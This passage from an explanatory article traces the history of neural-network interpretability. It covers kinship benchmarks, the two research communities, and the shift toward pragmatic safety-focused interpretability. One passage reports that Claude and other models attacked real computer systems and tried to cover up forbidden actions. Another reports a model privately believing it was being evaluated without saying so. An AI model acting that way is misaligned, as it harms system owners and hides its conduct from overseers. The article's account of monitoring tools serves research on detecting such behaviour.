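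The published description of the dataset is also inconsistent. Hinton's trees contain no cousins, since Arthur and Jennifer have no children, and nobody in them has a mother with a sister or a father with a brother. Three of the five new chain relations would therefore have no examples in families of that shape. The extended data contain 480 people and 2,240 triples, exactly 20 times the original numbers, so 40 unaltered families would already account for every triple. Adding six relations to the original 12 should give 18, but Jia and colleagues report 14. Until someone explains these figures, the scores are weak evidence about any of the methods.

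Jia and colleagues' network did less well on real kinship data. Another benchmark, also called Kinship, records the terms that 104 Alyawarra people in central Australia used for one another. It's easy to confuse with Hinton's data, which have 104 questions. The network ranked the right person first 54 percent of the time on this benchmark, compared with 62 percent for another model, NBFNet. So a method can do very well on exact, invented rules and less well on the way people use kinship terms. Neither dataset tests whether a system can learn about families from text, because both supply the people and relations as ready-made symbols.

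### Two communities and some rediscoveries

Researchers who study language models have often repeated earlier work without knowing it. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace this to how the field formed. Their account of its history starts with the networks of the 2010s, about 30 years after Hinton's diagram.

Researchers in language processing began publishing studies on what neural networks learn about grammar around 2016, and founded a workshop, BlackBoxNLP, in 2018. They trained probes, examined attention and looked for units that tracked sentiment or syntax. A second community grew out of research on images. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in 2020, to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. Studying circuits was new for image networks,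 but when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, other researchers were already pursuing much the same goals.

The two groups had little contact at first. Many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning, and worried that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, while the older community published at academic conferences. Popular guides for newcomers often covered the literature only from 2021 or 2022 onward.

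As a result, a popular guide attributed activation patching, which works much like the swaps described earlier, to a 2022 paper. Two groups had already used it on neural networks in 2020.

The loss of earlier warnings was more serious. By 2019, language researchers knew that a badly designed probe could appear to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues had to make a similar point about sparse autoencoders in 2025. Mechanistic researchers also revived gradient-based measures of importance, which Mozer and Smolensky had used for hidden units in 1988. Olah had chosen the word "mechanistic" partly to set his work apart from such methods.

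The newcomers also advanced the study of attention heads. Earlier researchers had described what single heads do, and the work on "ABABA" showed how heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the new community with more often testing its claims about attention by intervening on models, and with much of the field's recent growth. By 2024, many language researchers had adopted the "mechanistic" label themselves, and it had become so broad that a paper described as mechanistic might contain a causal test or only a description of a model's activity.

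### Retreat from full explanation

Mechanistic interpretability researchers set an ambitious goal. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for the equivalent of an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

The interpretability teams at two leading companies have since turned to more limited goals. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly make advanced AI safer. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda pointed to Anthropic's research on whether Claude can tell that it is being evaluated, in which adding a vector to the model's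 activity had worked better than more complex methods. He argued that researchers should judge their work by measurable tasks connected to safety.

Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, 2026. The team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, he writes, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and the need for partial ones has become more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

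Lindsey reports better progress with tools that translate a model's activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces one such tool, which uses two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second tries to recover the vector from that description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed occasions when the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this.

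Training rewards the two copies only for recovering the vector, so nothing directly requires the descriptions to be true. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They also explain less than researchers originally aimed to explain. A description of Colin's vector might be "English, youngest generation", which doesn't explain how the network uses that information to identify his aunts.

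### Did small models mislead the field?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire disputed the view that full explanation is out of reach. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers became pessimistic because they misread a few early examples, some of which he had helped to produce.

In 2019, Cammarata and Olah studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and found what looked like a car feature spread over unrelated dog units. They took this as evidence of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later unit uses that combination, so the car feature wasn't there. Another famous unit responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* article, he now thinks it detects a V shape they share.

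He also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new version.

If Cammarata is right, the field made the mistake McCloskey warned about in the comparison with animal models. Toy networks had shown that superposition can happen when features are sparse and units are scarce. But only experiments on a particular large network can show whether superposition explains the confusing units in it.

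Cammarata's evidence from large models is preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 percent of units have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs, counting a unit's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only 1.7 percent of units interpretable, by its most generous measure. He attributes apparently mixed units mostly to growth during training. One unit first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". But he warns that his percentages depend on how many of a unit's weaker responses one includes and on what one considers a single job. With a loose enough definition of related jobs, almost any unit could seem to fit the pattern, so a stricter test would have people use a unit's label to predict its responses to new texts.

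*Media Monitor* reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent are more compatible than they look, because labelling a unit is only a small part of explaining a network. Hinton could label half of his person units, but those labels didn't explain how the central layer combined "Colin" with "aunt".

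Partial labels can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual units in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

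It is less clear how far such results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), LessWrong user testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody knows whether it applies to models whose designs companies haven't published. The user also notes that one original purpose of mechanistic interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Hinton's family trees can't help with that, because they provide only 104 questions and a researcher can check every answer.
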